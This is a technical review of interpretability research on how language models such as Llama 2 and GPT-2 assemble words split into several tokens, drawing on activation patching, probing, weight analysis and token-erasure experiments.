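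| Country name in the prompt | Correct capitals |
|---|---|
| Intact | 95% |
| Split in two | 88% |
| Split, with random MLP outputs removed | 74% |
| Split, with the MLP outputs matching the country removed | 41% |

The drop to 41% is substantial because the matching outputs came from only about 5% of the layers, or one or two of the 32. The comparison would be stronger if the random outputs had come from similar depths, since some layers matter more than others regardless of their output. Even then, it would show only that these MLPs help build the word, not that they look it up as if in a dictionary. Busigin and Pinter dispute the dictionary account because scaling an early MLP's output up or down changed the quality of the assembled word smoothly.

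### What the weights of GPT-2 favour

These results all depend on the words the researchers chose to test. Kamoda and colleagues avoided this dependence by analysing the weights of layer 0 in GPT-2 Small, which has 12 attention heads per layer. They examined which pairs of tokens and positions each head is set up to connect.

An attention head gives every available position j a score from the viewpoint of the current position i, and the softmax turns these scores into attention weights. In layer 0 the inputs are still simple. Each is the sum of a token's embedding e and a vector p that GPT-2 learned for the position, divided by the standard deviation σ of that sum:

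x_i = (e_i + p_i) / σ_i

The remaining parts of the normalisation are linear, so Kamoda and colleagues folded them into the head's weights. They also dropped anything that adds the same amount to every j, because the softmax ignores it. The score then becomes

s_ij = x_i · W · x_j + b · x_j

where W combines the head's query and key matrices, and b comes from its query bias. Putting in the expression for x and multiplying out gives six terms:

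| Term | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| e_i · W · e_j / (σ_i σ_j) | the two tokens |
| p_i · W · p_j / (σ_i σ_j) | the two positions |
| e_i · W · p_j / (σ_i σ_j) | the current token and the other position |
| p_i · W · e_j / (σ_i σ_j) | the current position and the other token |
| b · e_j / σ_j | the other token alone |
| b · p_j / σ_j | the other position alone |

The first term gives each pair of tokens an affinity that depends only on the two tokens, apart from a small effect of position on σ. Kamoda and colleagues fixed the current token and ranked all 50,257 vocabulary items by their affinity with it as the earlier token. In head 7, "sap" ranked first for "iens" and "Al" ranked second, forming "sapiens" and "Aliens". For "yo", "Tok" ranked first.

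To test this beyond a few examples, they checked how well each head's affinities picked out token pairs that are often adjacent in web text. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, head 7 scored 0.88, the highest of the 12. Head 1 scored 0.40. Its affinity was strongest between identical tokens, which is of little use for joining different fragments.

One of the two terms that depend only on position rises fairly steadily towards the current position, and the other oscillates. After the softmax, together they concentrate attention on the most recent tokens. In real text, head 7 behaved much as expected from these terms.

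Because the terms add up before the softmax, their effects on attention multiply. GPT-2 Small divides each score by 8 and then exponentiates it, so a candidate whose affinity is 16 points higher than another's gets about 7.4 (e²) times as much attention. If being closer adds another 16 points, the ratio becomes about 55 (e⁴). A nearby fragment that is also a likely partner can therefore outweigh many tokens that are only nearby or only likely partners.

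This structure would suit word assembly, but also other tasks. Head 7 also links "Jackson" to "Michael" and "chloride" to "sodium", and a model could use such links to recognise names or common phrases, or to predict the next token. Kamoda and colleagues point out that the preference for nearby tokens also applies to words that need no assembly, and they haven't found what would switch it off for those words.

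Their analysis covers only where the head reads from, not what information it carries to the current position or how later layers use that information. Basu and colleagues compressed this layer's value matrices, and their results suggest that GPT-2 Small depends little on that information in ordinary text.

The method is also hard to extend to other models and to deeper layers. It works because GPT-2 adds position vectors to its embeddings. Llama models instead build position into the attention calculation, so the same six terms don't exist there. Deeper layers are difficult because their inputs already mix information from many tokens.

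### Turning assembled words into new tokens

If a model assembles a usable representation of a split word, it should be able to take that representation back as a single token. Kaplan and colleagues tried this with Llama-2-7b. They took the state at a word's last fragment, from the earliest layer where they could read the word with the repetition method, and converted that state into an embedding.

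The conversion uses the existing vocabulary. For each token t, they recorded its state h(t) at that layer when the model received the token alone. They then found the matrix T that brings these states closest to the tokens' embeddings e(t), by minimising the sum over all tokens of

‖T · h(t) − e(t)‖²

The matrix T can rotate or reflect vectors but not stretch them. Applying T to the state of a split word produces an embedding for that word, and a second matrix produces an output vector so that the model can also write the new token. A short training run then refined the new vectors without changing the rest of the model.

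On English Wikipedia, the model with the larger vocabulary predicted 51.9% of tokens correctly, compared with 52.2% for the original. When the new embeddings were made by averaging those of the fragments, accuracy was 47.3%. The larger vocabulary also encoded the text in 10.5% fewer tokens. The model did somewhat worse on the new words themselves. It predicted either the new token or the word's original first fragment 28.4% of the time, while the original model predicted the first fragment 32.2% of the time.

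In *Defragmenting Language Models*, Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026) applied the method to 14 languages, mainly with Qwen3-30B-A3B. The method is needed more outside English. For example, Qwen3's tokenizer uses nearly ten times as many tokens for a text in Odia, an Indian language, as for the same text in English, which makes the model slower and more expensive to use.

The researchers compared several ways of creating starting embeddings for the same new words, then trained the embeddings in every case. Starting from the assembled representations worked best for most languages in non-Latin scripts, with gains of about 20 points for several of them on topic classification and reading comprehension. Averaging the fragments worked best for languages in the Latin script, in contrast to Kaplan and colleagues' result on English. The assembled representations also did poorly for languages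 that the model doesn't officially support, as one would expect if it had never learned their words.

Detokenization also helped to choose which words to add to the vocabulary. The usual method adds the most frequent token sequences. In five languages whose words the tokenizer splits heavily, Mehta and colleagues got a better balance of accuracy and text length by adding words that they could read from the model's states, even when they used averaged embeddings for both sets of additions. However, their set contained only whole words, while the frequency method also adds parts of words. A fairer test of detokenization would compare readable words with equally frequent words that the model fails to assemble.

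They also found that models can assemble a word in stages. For example, "Layla" is split into "L", "ay" and "la". "Lay" was readable at the second fragment after layer 0, and "Layla" at the last fragment after layer 4. This suggests that some joining can begin in the first layer, but the objection to the repetition test applies here too, because a state that held "L" and "ay" separately might also pass.

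Mehta and colleagues used these intermediate pieces to add two to three times as many items to the vocabulary. A piece such as "the" occurs in many words, so they had to choose among several states for it. Using the state that became readable in the earliest layer worked about as well as averaging them all, or somewhat better. Early states therefore seem good enough to serve as embeddings.

These are demanding tests of what an assembled representation contains, because the model has to use it to interpret text. They don't show that the model relies on the same representation when it processes the fragments normally.

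### Readable words that the model may not need

In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave three models multiple-choice questions split into single characters. They then counted how many of the usual tokens they could read from the states at each layer. A token counted as recovered if it was among the five closest matches at any position.

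| Model, on easy science questions | Accuracy with normal tokens | Change with single characters | Tokens recovered at the best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 96.8% | −3.5 points | 96.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.6% | −2.3 points | 53.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88.6% | −35.8 points | 69.9% |

More words were readable in Llama than in Qwen, yet Llama lost far more accuracy. Readability at the best layer alone is evidently a poor guide to how much accuracy a model loses. In Llama, only about a quarter of the tokens were readable in the early layers, and most of the rest became readable in the middle layers or later.

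Yang and colleagues then removed each recovered token's direction from the states at its characters, in every layer from a chosen one onward. Accuracy fell greatly when the removal started in the early layers, even in Llama, where few words were readable by then. The removal had little effect when it started after most of Llama's words had become readable, so the model no longer needed those late representations to answer the questions.

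Starting early also changes more layers, so it would probably do more harm anyway. But a second experiment also suggests that the early layers matter. When the researchers blocked attention between characters of the same token in the first five layers, fewer words became readable and accuracy fell. This is consistent with Kaplan and colleagues' proposal that a word's fragments first have to exchange information through attention.

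## Locating word assembly by patching single components

Busigin and Pinter used activation patching to look for the component that puts a word into a model's hidden state, since being able to read the word there doesn't identify its source. They took the outputs of single components from runs in which Llama 2 7B had assembled a split word well, copied them into runs in which it had assembled one badly, and measured how much of the first word was transferred. This is the most direct causal evidence on word assembly so far, and it points mainly to layer 1.

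### A score for assembled words

Busigin and Pinter took 8,933 English words that are single tokens in Llama 2 7B and gave the model each one both whole and in fragments. They used the whole word as the reference for the split one. If the model joins the fragments properly, its state at the last fragment should end up close to its state for the whole word.

They call this closeness canonicity. With s for the residual stream at the last fragment and w for the stream at the intact word, it is their cosine similarity:

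canonicity = (s · w) / (‖s‖ ‖w‖)

Busigin and Pinter measured both states after the second-to-last layer, which is layer 30 in Llama 2 7B. At about this depth, the similarity between the two states was the best guide to what the model would predict next, but it was a much poorer guide after the final layer.

For example, "shown" has a canonicity of 0.96 when split into sh + own and 0.29 when split into show + n. After show + n, the model's top prediction is "ights", as if the n had begun the word "nights".

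To check the score against behaviour, they ranked split words by canonicity and compared the model's next-token predictions after the split and intact versions.

| Split words | Average canonicity | Same top prediction as the intact word | KL divergence from the intact word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fifth | 0.97 | 78% | 0.09 |
| Worst fifth | 0.65 | 24% | 1.86 |

Canonicity therefore tracks behaviour well, though even in the best fifth the top prediction differs for 22% of words. A canonicity of 0.65 doesn't mean that the model has assembled 65% of a word, because states for different words resemble each other somewhat, so the score can be well above zero even when assembly has failed.

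### One patch, step by step

The words "poor" and "error" share their last fragment when split into po + or and err + or. Llama 2 7B assembles the first well and the second badly. To test the attention part of layer 1, one would

1. run the model on "poor" as a single token and record its state after layer 30
2. run it on po + or and save what layer 1's attention adds to the stream at "or"
3. run it on err + or, but replace what layer 1's attention adds at "or" with the saved output
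4. compare the state at "or" after layer 30 with the state recorded for "poor".

The comparison is with "poor" rather than "error" because the saved output can only carry information about "po". If layer 1's attention is how information about the previous fragment reaches the last one, the patched model should process "err" + "or" partly as "poor".

Busigin and Pinter report the result as the share of a gap that the patch closes. On average, the state after a failed split such as err + or had a similarity of 0.44 to the partner word, and the partner's own successful split scored 0.91. Patching layer 1's attention raised 0.44 to 0.69, so it closed

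(0.69 − 0.44) / (0.91 − 0.44) = 53%

of the gap.

This design requires the two words to share their last fragment. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, show why with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two together. If both words in the input are wrong, restoring the head's output alone has no effect, because the neuron still lacks "Peace". Word assembly also needs both the earlier fragment and the last one. In po + or and err + or, the last fragment is already right, so a patch to attention can show its effect.

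Other pairs share their first fragment, as ad + vanced and ad + just would. Attention has the same fragment to pass on in both words, but the MLP has to combine it with a different fragment in each. Busigin and Pinter built 12,663 pairs for Llama 2 7B, about half of each type, and kept only pairs whose canonicity differed by at least 0.30.

### Attention and the MLP in layer 1

Patching layer 1's attention closed 53% of the gap in pairs that share the last fragment. In pairs that share the first fragment, it closed only 1%, while patching layer 1's MLP closed 52%. Busigin and Pinter conclude that attention brings a signal about the earlier fragment to the last position and that the MLP combines this signal with the fragment already there.

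Most of the attention signal comes from heads 24, 27 and 28. Head 27 alone closed 17% of the gap. Its output at the last fragment was almost identical for two words with the same first fragment (a cosine similarity of 0.998) and very different for words with different first fragments (0.144). The head therefore seems to encode which fragment came first, whatever follows it, which doesn't require recognising the word.

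The patches also changed the model's predictions. The figures below compare the patched predictions with those the model makes after the intact partner word. As a control, Busigin and Pinter copied the same component's output from an unrelated word.

| Run | Attention patch: same top prediction | Attention patch: KL divergence | MLP patch: same top prediction | MLP patch: KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
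| Failed split, unpatched | 3.5% | 3.75 | 1.9% | 4.14 |
| With output from an unrelated word | 3.9% | 3.49 | 2.9% | 3.68 |
| With output from the partner word | 27.6% | 1.76 | 26.8% | 1.89 |
| Partner's successful split | 60.4% | 0.43 | 64.0% | 0.30 |

Changing one component at one position thus makes the model continue a different word in about a quarter of cases. The effect may fall short of 100% partly because "err" remains at the earlier position in the patched run, where later layers can still read it.

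Busigin and Pinter tested whether layer 1's attention does the same for any two neighbouring tokens. They made 1,000 sequences of two ordinary words, paired like "the cat" and "a cat", and patched layer 1's attention at the second word. An ordinary pair has no single-token version, so they measured similarity to the state in the run that supplied the patch. By this measure, the patch closed 6.2% of the gap for ordinary pairs and 50.8% for split words.

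An eightfold difference is strong evidence that the layer does something special for split words. But the comparison doesn't distinguish word fragments from fixed phrases. A compound such as "social security" also has a meaning that can't be worked out from its parts, and the same heads might handle it similarly. Lad and colleagues' broad definition of detokenization would include both.

The MLP result is harder to interpret. When two words differ in their last fragment, the MLP's output can differ just because the fragments' embeddings differ. Copying that output could give later layers only the identity of the last fragment, "vanced", which they could then combine with "ad" themselves. Copying from an unrelated word doesn't control for this, because the unrelated word usually ends in a different fragment. A better control would copy the output from another word that also ends in "vanced".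 If that closed much less of the gap, the MLP's output would have to depend on the combination of fragments.

Busigin and Pinter argue against the internal dictionary proposed by Kaplan and colleagues because canonicity changed smoothly when they scaled an early MLP's output up and down. They infer that the MLP continuously transforms its input instead of retrieving a stored word. This counts against strictly all-or-nothing retrieval, but the residual stream is a sum, so even a word vector retrieved from a dictionary would fade gradually if scaled down. Varying the strength of the attention signal going into the MLP would be more informative, because it would show whether the word appears suddenly.

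### Longer words

For words split into more than two fragments, Busigin and Pinter compared pairs that differ only in the first fragment, such as ant + ic + ipa + tion and part + ic + ipa + tion. They copied the entire residual stream at the last fragment after each layer in turn. In Llama 2 7B, this closed 80% of the gap by layer 2 for two-fragment words, by layer 5 for three-fragment words and by layer 6 for six-fragment words.

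The third fragment therefore adds three layers, while the next three together add only one. Besides the number of fragments, it matters how far the differing fragment is from the end of the word. In 4,609 pairs of three-fragment words that differed in the middle fragment, the patch closed 80% of the gap by layer 3, two layers sooner than when the first fragment differed.

The middle fragments seem to relay information from earlier fragments. To test this, Busigin and Pinter reversed the direction of the patch, replacing the state at a middle fragment in a successful run with the state from the failed run. Both words have the same token there, so any harm must come from what that position gathered from earlier fragments.

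In five-fragment words, each middle position mattered for only two or three layers, and these layers were about one layer deeper for each successive position. In "anticipation", for example, information about "ant" could move to "ic" and from there to "ipa" slightly later. Replacing all the middle states together reduced canonicity by up to 9% in three-fragment words and 21% in five-fragment words.

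The 21% is about 1.6 times the sum of the separate effects, about 13%, so the relays can partly compensate for each other. Most of the canonicity also remains without them, probably because the last fragment can attend directly to the first. But Busigin and Pinter replaced the states at only one layer at a time, and the middle positions could recover some of the lost information in later layers, so the relays may matter more than these measurements show.

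Closing 80% of the gap by layer 2 doesn't prove that the word is complete by then. The patch shows only when the necessary information has reached the last position. It copies the whole stream at that position, including fragments that the model has gathered but not yet joined, and the remaining 29 layers can join them. This may explain why Kaplan and colleagues could read most words only several layers later.

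### Twelve models and three ways to encode position

Busigin and Pinter repeated the patches in eleven other models. In every one, attention first moved information between fragments, and MLPs contributed in the same layers or soon after, but the depth varied widely. The last three columns show the first layer after which copying the stream at the last fragment closed at least 80% of the gap.

| Model | Position encoding | Number of layers | Gap closed after layer 1 | Two fragments | Three | Four |
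|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | rotary | 28 | 82.8% | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Pythia 410M | rotary | 24 | 74.0% | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | rotary | 32 | 62.2% | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Llama 2 7B | rotary | 32 | 60.5% | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Pythia 1B | rotary | 16 | 59.9% | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | rotary | 26 | 51.9% | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| BLOOM 7B1 | ALiBi | 30 | 51.0% | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| OPT 1.3B | learned absolute | 24 | 25.8% | 7 | 10 | 11 |
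| OPT 6.7B | learned absolute | 32 | 15.7% | 10 | 13 | 14 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | learned absolute | 24 | 4.0% | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| GPT-2 Large | learned absolute | 36 | 2.3% | 7 | 13 | 15 |
| GPT-2 XL | learned absolute | 48 | 2.3% | 7 | 14 | 17 |

Busigin and Pinter summarise this as 1–5 layers for models with rotary position encoding and 5–10 for models with learned absolute positions. Width, depth, number of parameters, training data and tokenizer don't separate the two groups. GPT-J and GPT-Neo share their training data and tokenizer, yet GPT-J reaches 80% after layer 1 and GPT-Neo after layer 5. But GPT-J is more than four times as large, so even this pair doesn't isolate the effect of position encoding.

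The twelve models are also not fully independent, since three are versions of Pythia. Leaving out BLOOM, four model families use rotary position encoding and three use learned positions. If position encoding made no difference, the three learned-position families would be the slowest by chance one time in 35.

The contrast is clear in the number of layers but not in the share of the network. Pythia 1B reaches 80% on two-fragment words after 4 of its 16 layers (25%), while GPT-2 XL does so after 8 of 48 (17%). If detokenization is a stage, its length seems to depend on how many steps the work requires, and a deeper model doesn't necessarily use more layers for it.

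The three encodings give attention different access to distance. GPT-2's learned position vectors stand for absolute positions, such as 6 or 7. Rotary encoding instead rotates the query and key vectors, whose dot product gives the attention score. In each pair of coordinates, the rotation angle is the position times a fixed rate θ, so the pair contributes

|q| |k| cos(φ + (i − j)θ)

where i and j are the two positions and φ is the angle between q and k before rotation. The positions enter only through their difference i − j. ALiBi, which BLOOM uses, subtracts a penalty from the score in proportion to the distance.

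Busigin and Pinter suggest that a head in a rotary model can pick out the previous token sharply as early as layer 1, while a model with learned positions first has to compute which tokens are neighbours. They say they haven't tested this.

Evidence from other research is mixed. *Deconstructing Positional Information* (2025) describes small models trained with rotary encoding on an artificial task that depends on position. Removing one particular head in the first layer made accuracy collapse, while removing any other head had little effect. The explanation predicts this kind of early work, concentrated in few components.

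But Kamoda and colleagues found that learned positions already draw attention to the most recent tokens in layer 0 of GPT-2 Small, so the model doesn't need several layers to get rough information about which tokens are near. Any delay would have to come from this preference being too broad to single out one neighbour. Li (2026) reports in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* that the main previous-token head is in layer 4 of GPT-2 Small and layer 5 of Pythia 410M, so it comes no earlier in Pythia, the rotary model. Pythia 410M has closed 80% of the gap on two-fragment words by layer 3, before this head runs, so other heads must account for most of that improvement.

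Where the test words appear in the text could also contribute to the difference. Busigin and Pinter put each word directly after the marker that begins a text. Kamoda and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small's position vector for the first position has an exceptionally high variance, which amplifies attention to that position. If larger GPT-2 models share this property, they may assemble words more slowly at the start of a text than in the middle. Repeating the patches with the words in the middle of a sentence would show whether the gap between the two groups narrows.

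### From artificial splits to ordinary text

All the words in the study are English, and each normally has its own token. Rare words, technical terms and many names have no single-token form, so canonicity isn't defined for them, although a model needs assembly most for these words. A model might assemble them sooner, or by another route, because they appear repeatedly in training as the same fragments, whereas "poor" usually appears as one token and rarely as po + or.

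Canonicity is also measured against the model's own state for the intact word, so a split word that the model could represent in a different but equally usable way would score as a partial failure. The pairs also differ between models. Busigin and Pinter required a canonicity difference of 0.30 in Llama 2 7B but only 0.05 in GPT-Neo, so the percentages in the table come from contrasts of unequal strength.

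To check whether the early signs of success carry over to real sentences, they took the fifth of split words with the highest canonicity as successes and the fifth with the lowest as failures. They then subtracted the failures' average state from the successes' average state, measured at the last fragment after layer 2. The resulting direction serves as a simple probe, since the model is more likely to assemble a new word the further the word's state lies along it. In Llama 2 7B, the probe scored 0.94 on isolated words (chance is 0.5). The same direction still scored 0.91 on other split words placed in Wikipedia sentences.

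This makes it less likely that the early signal is specific to isolated words. But leaving out the middle 60% of words made the task easier, and unlike the patches on isolated words, a probe can't show that layer 1 causes the success in a sentence.

### Patching compared with deletion

Basu and colleagues found that deleting layer 1 of Llama 2 7B is catastrophic, but the damage can't be attributed to word assembly because the same layer also produces the model's massive activations. These activations also arise in layer 1 of Llama 3.2 1B, a smaller related model. There, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, traced the trigger to a single coordinate of the MLP's input. In one example, this coordinate was 8.8 at the first token and at most about 1 at the others.

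Patching at the last fragment of a word leaves the massive activation at the first position unchanged. Deletion removes the layer's output at every position, including the first, and Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues showed in Llama 3 8B that removing one MLP output there eliminates attention sinks at every depth. Patching also replaces a component's output with one it produced for a similar input, rather than with zeros as deletion does. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching partly because it tends to keep the model closer to its normal range of states.

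The two methods also measure different things. Copying an output from a successful run shows that the output is enough to transfer the word, at least in part, but not that the model needs it. If two heads each carried enough information about "po", copying either head's output into the err + or run would produce "poor", but deleting either one alone from the po + or run would do no harm. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a general version of this for a simplified one-block model: the effect of a patch and the effect of an ablation depend on different quantities, and neither sets a limit on the other without further assumptions. Layer 1 could therefore be where Llama 2 7B normally assembles short words even if other layers could take over.

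In GPT-2 XL, the loss of word assembly can't be the main reason why deleting layer 0 is catastrophic. Lad and colleagues found that GPT-2 models break down without layer 0 but suffer little from losing any one later layer. In GPT-2 XL, patching the stream at the last fragment closes only 2.3% of the gap after layer 1 and doesn't close 80% until layer 7. Most of the assembly must therefore happen in layers that the model can lose one at a time with little average harm, though layer 0 may prepare the fragments for it.

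## When a model stops using a token's identity

Patching shows when the fragments of a word come together, but a model may go on using a fragment's identity after that point, or stop using it earlier. To say that the early layers have "consumed" a token could mean at least four things:

- other positions have finished reading the token
- the model has joined the token into a word
- a simple probe can no longer read the token's identity from its position
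- changing the state at the token's position no longer alters the predictions at later positions.

The restriction to later positions is necessary because the model computes each position's own prediction from the state at that position, so that state matters up to the last layer.

### One split word and one whole word

Llama-2-7b receives "Italy" as a single token. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, asked this model and two others with 32 layers questions such as "What is the capital of Italy?" In each run, they replaced the state at "Italy" at a single layer with the state at "France" from another prompt. The models answered "Paris" when the replacement was made up to about two-thirds of the way through the network. When it was made later, they still answered "Rome".

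The table combines this result with depths from other experiments. Those depths are typical figures for words of each kind, not measurements of these two words.

| Meaning of "consumed" | "patrolling" (pat + rolling) | "Italy" |
|---|---|---|
| Other positions have finished reading the token | "pat": by about layer 2 | by about two-thirds of the depth at the latest |
| The model has joined it into a word | easiest to read at layers 5–7 | no joining needed |
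| A simple probe can't read its identity | "rolling": mostly lost by about layer 9 | fades gradually |
| Changing its state has no effect on later predictions | "rolling": probably about two-thirds of the depth | about two-thirds of the depth |

"Italy" is a complete word before layer 0 runs, but its position keeps affecting the answer for about 20 layers. By contrast, the model moves the information it uses from "pat" to the rest of the word within a few layers, though a probe can still identify "pat" from its own position well after that.

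If changing a position's state has no effect on later predictions, the model is no longer using any information there, including the token's identity. But an effect doesn't prove that the model still uses the token's identity, because later positions may be using information about the word or the country instead.

### Token erasure

The figure of layer 9 comes from Feucht and colleagues, who studied Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b in 2024. They expected the last token of a name to store information about the tokens before it, so that "Wars" in "Star Wars" would store information about "Star". They trained linear probes on 428,000 tokens of the Pile. Each probe used the residual stream at one layer to predict the current token, the next one, or one of the three before it.

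Feucht and colleagues tested the probes on 5,063 factual prompts that Llama-2-7b completed correctly, such as one about the location of Mount Passel. At the last token of the subject, the probes' accuracy at identifying the current and preceding tokens fell rapidly in the early layers. The other tokens in the prompts showed no such drop. They called this effect erasure, and also found it at the last tokens of about 80,000 multi-token words from Wikipedia. On random text, accuracy declined smoothly over many layers instead.

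The first and middle tokens of the same names lost much less, which is evidence that the probes weren't simply worse at names. Single-token subjects also kept information about the preceding token at rates near 100%. That token lies outside the name, so the result suggests that erasure affects tokens within a unit but not those around it. It doesn't show whether a single-token word loses its own identity.

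Feucht and colleagues then used erasure to search for the units a model treats as words. They gave every sequence of n tokens a score,

ψ = [δ(last, 0) + Σ ± δ(t, i)] / (1 + 2n)

where δ(t, i) is the drop, between layers 1 and 9, in the probability that a probe at position t gives to the correct token i places away. The sum covers every position in the sequence and the two tokens before it (i = −1 and −2). Drops for tokens inside the sequence count as positive, and drops for tokens before it as negative. The method keeps the highest-scoring sequence in a document, then the next one that doesn't overlap with it, and so on.

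For "pat" + "rolling", the score adds two drops, subtracts three and divides by five. If nothing changes outside the word, the score can't exceed 2/5, or 0.4, even with complete erasure inside it. The corresponding limits are about 0.57 for three tokens and 0.67 for four. Nine of the ten highest-scoring sequences from the Pile in Llama-2-7b exceed the limit for their length, including "storm", which has two tokens and a score of 0.72. If the code follows the formula, these scores don't measure erasure alone, because part of each must come from the subtracted terms, which means that tokens before the sequence became easier to read between layers 1 and 9.

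The method recovered about 1,800 sequences from 500 Wikipedia articles for Llama-2-7b, and 45% of them were split words or names. It found only 1.6% of the split words in the text, partly because it discarded sequences that occurred just once. For Llama-3-8b, whose vocabulary is four times as large, 5% of the recovered sequences were split words or names, and others were stock phrases such as "by per capita income". Erasure is a poor way to detect individual words, though it may be clear on average.

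### Unreadable but not gone

A token's identity can become unreadable because the model has overwritten it or stored it in another form. Feucht and colleagues trained each probe on all kinds of tokens together. If the model stored identity in a different format at the ends of split words, such a probe could miss it. Probes trained only on those tokens would be a better test of whether the model had overwritten the identity.

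Later work on newer models gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, trained probes to identify the current token at every layer of models including Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. The probes' accuracy was high in the first layers and lowest around the middle of the network. It then partly recovered before falling again near the end.

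In a model that processes text from left to right, a recovery like this is hard to explain if the token's identity had been lost. Earlier positions never receive the token, and later positions can't send anything back, so the later layers can get the identity only from the state at the token's own position. Either the identity was there all along in a form the probe couldn't use, or the probe partly predicts the token from its context, as one might predict "Wars" after "Star". Rizwan and colleagues averaged over all tokens, so their result doesn't show whether the identity also recovers at the ends of split words.

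Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, also found information about spelling at the last tokens of words in Llama-2-7b. They added up the weights of 80 attention heads that copy exact tokens and multiplied the states by the resulting matrix. In the transformed states, "coding" minus "code" plus "dance" came closest to "dancing". For several tasks that change a word's spelling, such arithmetic worked better on the transformed states than on the raw ones. This shows that a model's own heads can extract information about written form that is hard to see in the raw state. It doesn't directly contradict erasure, because the words in these tasks weren't chosen for being split into multiple tokens.

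According to *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026), Nikolaou and colleagues proved that the state at the last position almost surely determines the entire input, so in principle no information about the input has to be lost.

### Replacing one position's state with an average

Testing whether the model still uses the information at a position requires an intervention. Csordás and colleagues ran a prompt up to a given layer, replaced the state at one position with an average state for that layer, and ran the remaining layers. The average came from many positions in many maths problems, so it contained almost nothing specific to the prompt. They did this for every position and layer and recorded the largest change in the probabilities of the answer tokens.

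On a simple arithmetic problem, every token in Llama 3.1 8B stayed important until about the middle of the network (layer 16 of 32) and hardly mattered after that. Llama 3.1 70B showed the same pattern relative to its depth, while Qwen 3 models used the tokens for longer. The pattern in the first half was less clear for a two-step factual question. These results come from individual prompts, so the midpoint is only a rough guide.

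Even so, it is much later than word assembly. In the related Llama 2 7B, assembly is largely over by layer 2 for words of two fragments and by layer 6 for words of six. The numbers in a simple sum usually need no assembly.

But the intervention replaces everything at the position with an average, so it can't show that the model is still using the token's identity. By layer 10, the state at the 7 in "5 + 7" might include the number's value, its role as the second number in a sum, or a partial result. Csordás and colleagues found that later steps of a calculation didn't need their tokens at deeper layers than earlier steps did. This counts against partial results, but it doesn't show whether the model is using the number's value or the token's identity.

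One could test whether later positions depend on the token or its value by replacing the state at "7" with the state at "seven" from a matching prompt, which changes only the token. If the answer stayed the same, but a state from "8" changed it, later positions would depend on the value. The experiment with Italy and France can't distinguish the two because it changed the token and the country together.

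In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) identified attention heads that copy whole words or names, which they call concept induction heads. They recorded the outputs of 80 of these heads while Llama-2-7b translated a word from Spanish into Italian, then inserted those outputs into a run where the model was translating a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model then tended to write the Chinese translation of the Spanish word. The heads' outputs were therefore largely independent of the tokens used to write the word in a particular language. Concept induction heads are most common in the early-to-middle layers and attend to the last token of words that are split into several tokens, so by those layers at least some later positions receive a word's meaning from its last token.

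The depth at which earlier positions stop mattering also depends on the intervention. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz replaced the states at all earlier positions with random vectors of the same length. On questions about capitals, this was harmless only in about the last 30% of the layers. Freezing the earlier positions, so that every later layer read the same states, was harmless from about halfway through the network. By that point the earlier positions needed no further processing, although the current position was still reading them.

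On sums of single digits in Llemma-7B, a model trained for mathematics, random vectors were harmless only in about the last 10% of the layers, far later than the midpoint that Csordás and colleagues found. Both the models and the interventions differ. Putting random vectors at every earlier position also overwrites the first position, so some of the damage may come from losing the attention sinks. Replacing the state of a single number leaves the sinks in place.

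### Copying and spelling

Some tasks need the exact tokens. To copy a nonsense string, for example, a model can't rely on meaning and has to reproduce the tokens one by one. Feucht, Todd and colleagues found heads that copy single tokens, in addition to the heads that copy words. The token-copying heads were scattered through the four models they studied but were more likely to appear in late layers.

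Replacing the outputs of the 32 strongest token-copying heads with averages made Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b paraphrase text instead of copying it. Llama-2-7b changed "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines", and Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop as a single line with the same apparent purpose. In Llama-2-7b, removing token-copying heads also ruined the copying of nonsense tokens but left the copying of English words intact. Results for Pythia-6.9b were less clear.

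An attention head in a late layer can copy an earlier token only if the state at that token's position still identifies it. Models could still erase token identity early at the ends of words, because the assembled word can take the place of its tokens, which can't happen in a nonsense string. For example, a model could copy "patrolling" by converting the assembled word back into tokens, even if the state at "rolling" no longer identified the fragments.

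Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, had four models spell single tokens letter by letter. Llama 3 8B spelled 94% of them without a mistake. They also trained a probe to predict each letter from the model's hidden state at the position just before it. The probe's accuracy dipped after the early layers and then rose sharply at one point, which in Llama 3 8B was about 45% of the way through the layers.

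In three of the four models, the layer where this happened also attended most to the token being spelled. The model therefore seems to retrieve information from the token's position around mid-depth, long after it would have combined the pieces of a split word. But attention weights don't show what that information is. It could be the token's identity or letters that earlier layers extracted.

In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) distinguished letter information stored at a word from letter information that appears when a prompt asks for it. They tested 16 models on sentences that merely contained a word and on questions about its letters, such as which came last. In every model, simple probes could read some of the letters at the word itself, and about 70% of this signal was already in the embedding. When the prompt asked for a letter, a second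 signal appeared at the answer position in the later layers, and it was stronger in larger models.

The model may read the word earlier than this late signal suggests, because the answer position already showed a smaller rise about 10% of the way through the network. The spelling might arrive then and change format later. Acharya and colleagues leave the mechanism open. They also tested whether putting the question before the word made its letters more readable at the word. This had no more effect than an arbitrary change of wording, so there is no sign that models preserve spelling specially when the question comes first.

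### Deleting a layer only at the ends of split words

Deleting a whole layer can't separate the four meanings of "consumed", because it removes everything the layer does at every position. In Llama 2 7B, deleting layer 1 disrupts the joining of "pat" and "rolling", removes the massive activation, and preserves whatever the layer would have overwritten at "rolling".

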